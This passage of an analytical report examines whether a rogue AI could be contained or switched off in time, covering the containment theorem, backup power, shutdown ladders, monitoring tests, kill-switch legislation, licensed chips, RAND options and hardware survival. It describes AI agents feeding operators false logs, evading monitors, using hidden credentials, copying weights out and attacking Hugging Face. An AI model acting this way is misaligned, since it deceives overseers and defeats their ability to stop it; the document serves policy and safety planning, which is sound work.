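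### The theorem that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Some people cite this proof to argue that isolation can't work even in principle, but the paper's title is much broader than its theorem.

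The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will stop or run forever. Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of the result, so the checker would be wrong about that program either way.

The step from halting to harm is short:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always gives the right answer about whether a program will harm people.
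2. Take any program *T* with input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
3. *T* can't harm anyone while it runs, because it has no connection to the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful if *T* halts, and harmless if *T* runs forever.
4. Use Harm on the new program. Its answer reveals whether *T* halts.
5. No procedure can decide that for every *T* and *I*, so Harm can't exist.

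Alfonseca and colleagues then define a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would need a procedure like Harm. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't apply here, because an engineer only needs to secure a particular machine in a particular building. A problem with no general solution can still have easy cases. For example, a program that prints one word and stops will clearly halt, even though no one can write a checker that works for every program.

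The definition of containment is also much stricter than an assessor needs. It requires the control strategy to let every harmless action through, which makes perfect prediction necessary. A defender willing to block some harmless actions does not need that prediction. A timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop the machine whether or not its program would ever have halted. A cap of 10 gigabytes on outgoing data also works without prediction, because the bits can be counted without understanding the program.

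The third step of the proof works only because *T* can't affect the outside world while it runs, which is what a physical barrier is supposed to achieve. Since the proof relies on some programs being perfectly isolated, it can't show that isolation is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues recognize that engineers can prove useful things about restricted programs, and give train scheduling as an example. They argue that this won't help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to solve problems such as epidemics and climate change needs powerful sensors and information about the whole world. They may be right, but this is an argument about usefulness, similar to Vinge's objection to strict rules. People might well decide that a fully isolated system isn't worth building, or connect it to the outside because a competitor has done so, but neither choice follows from the theorem.

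For a system that rewrites itself, the theorem rules out an automatic checker that approves every harmless rewrite and rejects every harmful one. A company that ran only the rewrites it could prove safe would miss some useful improvements, as the Gödel machine would.

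## Testing whether it could be switched off in time

Switching a system off helps only if people finish before a copy is running somewhere else. Counting from the moment the system starts to leave, they need

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>copy</sub>.

A limit on outgoing data makes *t*<sub>copy</sub> longer. The other three times depend on the monitoring, who has the authority to give the order, and the building's equipment, some of which is designed to keep the machines running when the power fails.

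### Losing the grid

Cutting a data center's grid connection doesn't turn off its computers, because operators install backup power for exactly that event. The usual sequence is:

1. Batteries take over immediately. At full load they typically last 5 to 15 minutes.
2. Diesel generators start automatically, usually within a minute, and take over from the batteries.
3. The generators run until their fuel is gone. Many sites store enough for one to three days.

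In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their own power supplies at almost the same time. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, identifies two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost the grid.

A liter of diesel yields roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a 100-megawatt site running on generators would burn about 27,000 liters an hour, or 1.3 million liters in two days. A large tanker truck carries around 30,000 liters. Once the site's own tanks were empty, it would need almost one truckload an hour to keep running, and police could stop those trucks much more easily than they could find a hidden copy of a program.

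Some sites may not need the grid. By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers, according to figures from the data firm Cleanview cited in Haq (2026), *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation*. Developers may never build many of these plants. But a site with its own gas plant has no grid connection to cut, and if its gas arrives by pipeline, its fuel doesn't run out after two days. To shut it down, someone would have to close the pipeline or go into the building.

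The fastest physical way to switch off the AI is to cut the power inside the building, between the backup supply and the servers. This can be done in minutes, but it requires the operator's cooperation or forced entry. The weights stay on the disks, and whoever restores the power can load them again, so people also have to secure the disks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

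### Six ways to stop a system

Colgan and colleagues sort the possible responses to an out-of-control AI into six levels. Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Rung | Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
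| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and access keys | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach, or has itself lost control; a court order takes time |
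| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and the places where networks meet | There are many companies to reach, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The two lowest rungs already show signs of trouble. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in tests may have been able to get round monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used accounts and access keys their operators didn't know about.

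A single cause can make several of the six rungs fail together, so they may not be six independent chances to stop the system. Suppose each of the first five rungs has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail about once in 3,000 cases. But suppose that in 5 percent of cases the system feeds its operators false monitoring data, so nobody on any rung believes there is a problem. The chance that all five fail is then at least 5 percent, more than 150 times as high.

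Colgan and colleagues make the same point about the people who would give the order. A developer might be unwilling to stop the system for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system is acting on its own. The system might have turned the developer's access and monitoring against the developer. People might also take too long to agree that they had lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the right people, so an assessor shouldn't assume that they would happen together only through very bad luck.

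### The case where cutting the power matters most

The grid connection is irrelevant if a developer can stop its own model. In an emergency that threatened a whole country, officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside. Colgan and colleagues therefore focus on cases between these extremes, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut down the software.

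In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space at a data center. The license gives the original model's developer no control over the resulting agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

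The data center's operator could still switch off those machines. But outsiders would be asking it to cut off a paying customer who sees no problem, and it might reasonably want a court order first.

The white paper's central finding is that US officials have no fast legal way to cut the electricity themselves. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the system could have copied itself by then. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback.

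They leave out systems that can set themselves up elsewhere faster than people can detect them and order a shutdown. They think switching these off is unlikely to work, and say some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. This is more plausible for a scaffold than for a large model, which few devices could run. If the scaffold depends on a model in a data center, shutting down that model disables every copy of the scaffold until it finds another model.

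### An order that took an afternoon

Other areas of law can be faster than electricity law, as an order to Anthropic showed on Friday, June 12, 2026. The government was worried about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

- **1:15 p.m.** Officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
- **Afternoon.** In several calls, Amodei argued that the weakness was a narrow one, according to Fortune (2026).
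- **5:21 p.m.** A formal order arrived, barring all foreign nationals from using the models. This is the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
- **Late evening.** Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for everyone, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The formal order came about four hours after the first call, and more than two and a half hours after the original deadline. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It had to cut off all users because it couldn't reliably check their nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government lifted the order later that month.

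So the government can get a model withdrawn within a day if it finds a suitable law and the company obeys. The law in this case covered exports. It applied to the models because they had foreign users, and it required Anthropic to end those users' access. Ending access doesn't turn off the machines or secure the weights, so the law would have done little about a system that had stopped obeying Anthropic.

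### Stopping by default

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its monitoring so that it pages researchers and security engineers when a model appears to take a misaligned or dangerous action. For the most severe alerts, the responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

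OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the system running, so an unclear case leads to a pause. Under the opposite rule, the system would keep running until someone proved there was danger, and it could gain time by creating confusion. In 30 minutes, a link of one gigabit a second can carry 225 gigabytes, which is more than three times the size of the 70-gigabyte Qwen model but only 7.5 percent of a three-terabyte one.

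The 30 minutes begin only when an alarm goes off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring from the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught in all ten. If real attacks were as hard to detect, even an instant shutdown procedure would never start for half of them. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since repaired.

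Axios also describes Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need. MuleSoft says a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product is probably useful against an agent that works through known accounts, but it belongs on the second rung of the Brown ladder, where the typical failure is an account that nobody knows about.

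### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the US government a shutdown power specifically for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

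Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's main terms. The bill covers a system only if training it costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

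Whether a fine of $20 million a day would be enough depends on the company's revenue. If a company earns $500 million a year from a system, or about $1.4 million a day, the fine would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue, which it might pay for a few days while it argued in court.

The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened days before it. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The bill might also not cover the example in the Brown white paper, because a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent, and the developer that does earn that much has no control over the agent.

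Better algorithms would weaken the cost test, as they weaken any fixed limit on training. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million to train next year. But Tom's Hardware reports that under the bill, Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The criticism applies only partly to this bill, which would require developers to build and maintain a way to shut their systems down. That requirement would strengthen the third rung but do less for the higher ones, where the developer has already lost control and someone else has to find the machines and cut their power.

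*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that a mandatory switch would itself be dangerous. This is worth taking seriously, partly because anyone who stole control of the switch could turn off a system that hospitals or utilities had come to rely on. But any shutdown mechanism carries that risk, including the ones developers already use, so this is mainly an argument for protecting the switch carefully and having a backup for the system.

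At the start of December 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

### Chips that need a license

All the methods so far require someone to act in time. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid operating license to run and would stop unless someone kept authorizing them. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but CNAS said that developers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the mechanism.

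An off switch could be built from chip licenses that expire. If each license lasts seven days and the expiry dates are evenly spread, refusing all renewals would stop half the chips within three and a half days and the rest within seven. One-hour licenses would stop them all within an hour, but a one-hour failure at the licensing office would then stop everyone's legitimate work too.

An expiring license has a major advantage over an off-switch because the chips stop running when it lapses. Nobody has to find the machines or persuade a data center's operator to shut them down, and backup generators make no difference.

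But a license doesn't affect chips made without the mechanism. If there were ten million AI chips in the world and 1 percent didn't need a license, that would leave 100,000 unrestricted chips. If a copy of a three-trillion-weight model needs 38 H100s, those chips could run more than 2,600 copies. Licensing could therefore make large training runs hard to hide long before it could stop every copy of a finished model.

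CNAS's plan was still a proposal in September 2026, according to Axios. An assessor should give it no weight for a present-day site unless the operator can show that the chips there have the mechanism and that it works.

### From first alarm to dark machines

The table estimates how long a shutdown would take in practice at one site with ordinary backup power, starting from the first alarm. The 30 minutes for a decision comes from OpenAI's procedure, and the four hours of argument comes from Anthropic's experience in June. The remaining times are assumptions.

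| Step | Cooperative operator | Contested order |
|---|---|---|
| Responders check the alarm | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Officials argue with the company, then issue an order | Not needed | 4 hours |
| The company refuses, and a court hears the case | Not needed | 3 days |
| The utility cuts the grid connection | Not needed | 1 day |
| Staff stop the model and cut the power indoors | 1 hour | They refuse |
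| The generators run out of fuel | Not needed | 2 days |
| **Total** | **1.5 hours** | **about 6.2 days** |
| Data that could leave at one megabit a second | 0.7 gigabytes | 67 gigabytes |
| Data that could leave at one gigabit a second | 675 gigabytes | 67 terabytes |

If the operator cooperated with a shutdown order, a three-terabyte model could send out less than a quarter of its weights, even over the faster link. If the order were contested for six days, the model could send out all its weights more than 20 times over that link, but only about 2 percent of them over the slower one. A strict limit on outgoing data can therefore make up for slow courts, at least for a large model. A 70-gigabyte model could send out nearly all its weights over the slower link in the same six days.

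The contested timeline falls to about 3.2 days if the court orders the data center's operator to cut the power inside the building, instead of ordering the utility to disconnect it. This removes the day allowed for the utility to act and the two days that the generators' fuel would last. If the operator still refused, police could carry out the order with an electrician's help. On a site with its own gas plant, an order to the utility would not cut the power.

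These totals leave out the time before the alarm, which may be the longest part. OpenAI's agents had been attacking Hugging Face for days before OpenAI realized it. If a system has used the faster link unnoticed for a week, it makes little difference whether the shutdown then takes an hour or six days.

An operator can measure most of its response times in a drill. Someone who isn't on the response team triggers an alarm without warning, and an observer records when each person answers, when the model stops, and when the servers' power draw reaches zero. A useful drill should also include a failure, such as a manager who can't be reached or a monitoring screen that wrongly shows no problem. It should test the backup supply too, because staff who have only practiced cutting the grid connection may discover during a real emergency that the generators have started and are keeping the servers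 running.

### When there are many copies

Shutting down one site is of little use if copies are already running at hundreds of others. Even a small chance of missing each copy adds up. If there are 1,000 copies and people have an independent 99.9 percent chance of finding and stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only 37 percent.

The surviving copies can also make more copies. If each copy makes one new copy a day and the defenders then remove 40 percent of the total, the number of copies still grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each day. To reduce the number, the defenders would have to remove more than half of the total every day. How fast copies could multiply in practice depends on how many suitable machines they can reach, and for the largest models that might be very few.

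*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, considers three extreme options a government could use against an AI whose copies have spread or are about to spread worldwide. The paper assumes that the AI threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, chose the options because they might have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice.

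Nuclear weapons exploded in space would produce electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, a conductor one centimeter long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But metal siding without windows weakens the field about tenfold, so the same conductor inside such a building would pick up only around 50 volts. Large computing facilities may have especially good shielding, and nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without trying it.

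One explosion would produce a strong pulse over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them. The pulses might well cripple the power grid, which could stop some of the machines but would also deprive people of electricity and communications when they most needed them. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and respond with nuclear weapons. An AI with shielded equipment or stored backups might recover sooner than its opponents. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better if people know where the machines are.

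**A global internet shutdown.** This would try to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. A government could attempt it in three ways:

- It could have the largest network companies stop announcing routes for traffic. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those companies are outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together.
- It could disable the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored records expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
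- It could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such meeting points and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest meeting points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

A shutdown could seriously disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of power and water plants. It would also leave every copy of the AI running, and people would have to organize the hunt for them without the internet. Vermeer considers the attack on the naming system perhaps the most practical of the three, but its effect depends on whether the AI needs that system, which engineers created for human convenience.

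Vermeer imagines two kinds of specialized AI for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. Both would need to break into computers and adapt faster than their opponent. The hunter would have an important advantage if its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI had to steal computing time wherever it could.

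Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two, but calls it highly speculative. People could lose control of the hunter too, and restrictions that keep it obedient may also make it too weak to win. Digital vermin would take computing power from hospitals and banks as well as from the rogue AI, and a built-in off-switch for the vermin would give the rogue AI something to attack.

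Vermeer suggests that a government could combine the options, perhaps releasing specialized AI first and then restricting the internet, with the pulse as a last resort. The specialized AI would have to come first because it needs networks to reach its targets. But Vermeer doubts even a combination would be enough, and argues for preventing the situation and planning with other countries in advance. The calculation about growing copies supports preparing early, since every option is more likely to work against ten copies than ten thousand.

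The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so it doesn't show that they would fail. If a model can run only on expensive servers, its copies may be in a limited number of buildings, and coordinated local shutdowns could be much more effective than any of the three global options. Governments and operators would need the kind of agreement that Vermeer recommends making before a crisis.

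### Finding out who is responsible

Even a government with good options might not know which to use. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise that tested this. Fifty people, including analysts and current and former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council in four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025.

In the first part, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was behind it. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

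Before they knew this, the players found that the best responses to different attackers conflicted. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

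Copies can spread during attribution. If their number doubled every day, one copy would become 128 over a week of uncertainty. RAND scripted that week, though, so the exercise doesn't show how long attribution would really take. It is better evidence of what experienced people would want to know and what they thought they lacked. Players in every session doubted that the government could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. They had no list of which infrastructure to unplug first, and noted that the government would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad.

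The players did identify a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolate data centers that might be compromised. A government could plan with data center operators in advance how to isolate them, including who may give the order and who will cut the power inside each building. It could then carry out the plan while investigators were still looking for the attacker.

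## Estimating how long the machines would run without people

If nobody cut the power but nobody did any upkeep either, an ordinary data center would probably stop within days because its electricity would run out, even though nearly all its chips would still work. A site with its own lasting power supply might run for months. These are rough estimates because nobody has tested this on a large data center.

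### What fails first

| What fails | How soon without people |
|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Probably within days |
| Backup generators | One to three days after the grid |
| Cooling | Minutes after the cooling plant stops, or hours after the water supply does |
| Power equipment, network and shared storage | About three months to the first outage that needs a person |
| Disks | 1 to 4 percent of servers a year |
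| Chips and their memory | 1 to 30 percent a year |

The best-known discussions of an unattended grid are about a zombie outbreak, which reasonably approximates the whole staff disappearing at once. The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* breaks the problem into how long a power plant can run unattended and how many plants have to fail before the transmission grid does. National Geographic concluded that the electricity system would quickly stop once people stopped doing certain routine tasks. The estimate of "within days" is a guess based on that reasoning.

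Much of the problem comes from small faults. Devices called reclosers can restore a line by themselves after a brief fault, but Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017) explains that after a lasting one, technicians have to clear the cause and close a breaker by hand. Operators also have to keep supply and demand in balance. Crump's *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (2022) recounts that operators had to disconnect customers when plants failed in the Texas winter storm of February 2021. Hackaday's *The 2003 Northeast Blackout and the Harsh Lessons of Grid Failures* (2023) describes how, in 2003, power lines shorted out on foliage, a power plant dropped off the grid, operators didn't adjust in time, and the failure spread across much of the northeastern grid.

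National Geographic expects small local grids with solar or wind power, storage and automatic controls to hold up best. A data center with such a supply could keep running long after the main grid failed. It would probably lose contact with the outside, though, because telecommunications depend entirely on stable electricity (*The consequences of large scale blackouts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum).

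Cooling can fail while the power is still on. If a rack of servers draws 100 kilowatts and nothing removes heat from the 100 liters of water circulating through it, the water warms by 30°C in about two minutes. The chips then have to slow down or switch off. Milder overheating causes errors in the chips' memory and in the links between them, as *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) notes.

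Some cooling systems also consume a lot of water. A 100-megawatt site that removed all its heat by evaporating water would need almost 150,000 liters an hour, so a million-liter tank would last less than seven hours. A site with a sealed cooling loop avoids this, but still has pumps and fans that wear out.

The equipment that a whole site shares is the next weak point. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia chips. In 855 days it had eight system-wide outages, which engineers had to end by restarting the system. None came from a faulty chip. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance, and one from power fluctuations during a tornado.

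Without people there would be no maintenance outages, which leaves six outages, or one every 142 days. If outages arrive at random at that rate, half of all systems would have one within 99 days, and only 8 percent would run for a year without one. Six outages at one university are weak evidence, and a company's data center may have more spare equipment. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a recent AI model, reports several power events that made the entire fleet of machines unusable.

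### Failure records from large clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the most quoted data on chip failures, from Meta's training of Llama 3. Over 54 days, the training run on 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' memory caused 72. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned server maintenance 32.

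The published breakdown contains an error that other writers have copied. It lists the 148 faulty chips as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The counts are probably right, because they add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to about 95 percent.

Adding the faulty chips to the memory failures gives a yearly rate per chip:

*λ* = (148 + 72) / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.09

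So about 9 percent of chips a year had a fault that stopped the training run. TrendForce reports the same figure.

Meta's newer data show a lower interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about 32,000 chips with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Llama 3 had about 3.8, assuming eight chips per server. Faulty chips and their memory caused 205 of the newer run's 678 interruptions, which works out to about 3 percent of chips a year. The paper attributes part of the improvement to aggressively removing malfunctioning chips. That helps the training run, but an unattended site would have no replacements for the chips it removed.

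Disks caused few interruptions, with 3 in one run and 30 in the other, or roughly 1 and 4 percent of servers a year. A bug in the drives' own software caused a growing number of the later failures.

The lowest fault rate comes from Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) followed 918 of them for 18 weeks while they ran finished models. The copies of the models restarted 5,762 times, but the researchers recorded three faults that required someone or something to reset a chip. That is about 1 percent of chips a year. The true rate could be higher, because in 1,319 of the restarts the researchers couldn't confirm that the chips were unharmed.

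Newer chips can be less reliable in some respects. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, perhaps because the H100s have more memory.

At the pessimistic end, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 percent of computing hardware fails each year. It bases this on the claim that chips in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average. That is hard to reconcile with the data in *SSH-Net* (2026), in which only 4,220 of Titan's 19,319 chips (22 percent) ever had either of the two kinds of failure studied. Thirty percent a year is therefore best treated as a bad case.

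### How many chips would be left

If a chip is equally likely to fail at any age, the share still working after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*λt*).

| Yearly failure rate *λ* | Basis | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Blackwell chips running models | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.03 | Meta's newer training run | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.09 | Llama 3 | 91% | 76% | 64% |
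| 0.30 | *GATE* | 74% | 41% | 22% |

Whole servers may fail faster than their chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If 2 to 5 percent of the servers were lost each month, between 54 and 78 percent would be left after a year without repairs.

A training job can be interrupted without a chip failing permanently. Kim and colleagues report that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. The Llama 3 rate may therefore considerably overstate permanent losses.

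On the other hand, an undamaged chip that hangs is useless until something restarts it. On Delta, one kind of chip fault could be cleared only by rebooting the whole server, and in one case recovery took 23 hours. Another fault produced memory errors for 17 days because nobody was monitoring the chip closely enough to reset it. At an unattended site, faults like these could become permanent.

The formula also ignores aging. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 95 percent of Titan's best-cooled chips survived three years. At a constant failure rate, about 90 percent would have survived six. Chips in the lowest positions in that group reached that rate, but only a little over 60 percent survived in the highest positions, which were warmer because cold air entered from below. The five-year figures in the table are probably too high for a site whose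 cooling is deteriorating.

### Why chip lifetime is the wrong limit

People estimating how long an AI system could last without upkeep often quote the lifetime of a chip, usually one to three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says technical analyses have "converged" on that range. Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor's tweet quoting an unnamed Google architect. Shilov then reported the tweet in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. The architect was probably being paid to answer investors' questions, work that rewards confident answers.

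Better evidence suggests that chips can last much longer. Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still fully used after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A system whose only goal was to keep running would not have that reason to scrap them.

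A site needs electricity, cooling, a network and chips all at once, so it stops when any one of them fails. Even a perfect figure for chip lifetime would therefore be the wrong one to use. At the Llama 3 failure rate, about 98 percent of the chips would still work on day 99, by which time half of all systems like Delta would have had an outage that needed engineers. If the diesel ran out on day three, more than 99.9 percent of the chips would still work.

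This mistake can mislead an assessor in either direction. An assessor who believes that chips last three years may expect an unattended system to run that long, when it would probably stop in the first week. The same belief may lead them to count on the chips wearing out within three years, when most could still be working at a site with solar power and reliable cooling.

A stopped site is also not a destroyed one, since most of the chips would work again if the power came back.

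### Why training stops before inference

Training is fragile because thousands of chips work on the same step and then combine their results, so if one chip fails, the others have to wait. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips in which any failure forced the whole job to restart.

The more parts a system has, the sooner one is likely to fail. If *N* parts each fail at rate *λ*, the average time to the first failure is 1/(*Nλ*). If network links last five years on average, a system with 100,000 of them will have its first failure after about 26 minutes on average. *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar estimate. In practice, *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for one on 16,000. Kim and colleagues cite a projection of about 14 minutes for 131,072 chips.

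Engineers have reduced the training time lost to failures. Salpekar and colleagues expected a training run on 100,000 chips to fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, which would leave 44 percent of the time for training. They divided the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that the other groups can continue while one recovers. This raised that share to 80 percent.

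None of this replaces broken hardware. The K2 team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use and had hardware problems almost every week. If each problem had permanently disabled a server, the spares would have lasted about a month, and the job would then have had to continue on fewer machines.

Inference tolerates failures much better because each copy of the model runs separately. The Blackwell cluster had about 150 copies and an average of 46 restarts a day. Each failure affected one copy, which typically came back in 3.5 minutes. Recovery took about 0.1 percent of the cluster's chip time. But the copies share power and cooling, so their failures are independent only when the fault is in a copy's own hardware or software.

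A copy can keep running after losing some of its chips. *FailSafe* (2025) tested software that rearranges a model across the remaining chips after each failure, using simulated failures on a cluster of 64 H100s. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least six of the chips in an eight-chip B300 server. At the Llama 3 failure rate, only 12 percent of such servers would still have all eight chips working after three years, but 71 percent would have at least six.

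An unattended system could therefore go on running long after it had lost the ability to train a large successor. Suppose a site starts with 32,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, and loses chips at the pessimistic rate of 30 percent a year:

1. Finishing the same run within a year takes about 9,100 chips at the start, allowing for losses along the way.
2. The site falls below that number after a little over four years.
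3. If each copy needs 38 chips, the site can still run about 240 copies at that point.
4. It would be down to its last 38 chips after about 22 years.

The last figure assumes that power and cooling never fail and that chips don't age, so it is not a forecast. Better algorithms could also keep training possible for longer. But the gap between four years and 22 is large enough that an assessor should estimate the two separately. Losing the ability to train would end one route to self-improvement, but hundreds of copies would still be running and could improve their scaffold.

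### How much upkeep machines do now

Software already handles much of the recovery from failures. NVIDIA's *Which GPU systems detect a failing accelerator and resume the job* (2026) describes a product that detects a failing chip, isolates it and restarts the job. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

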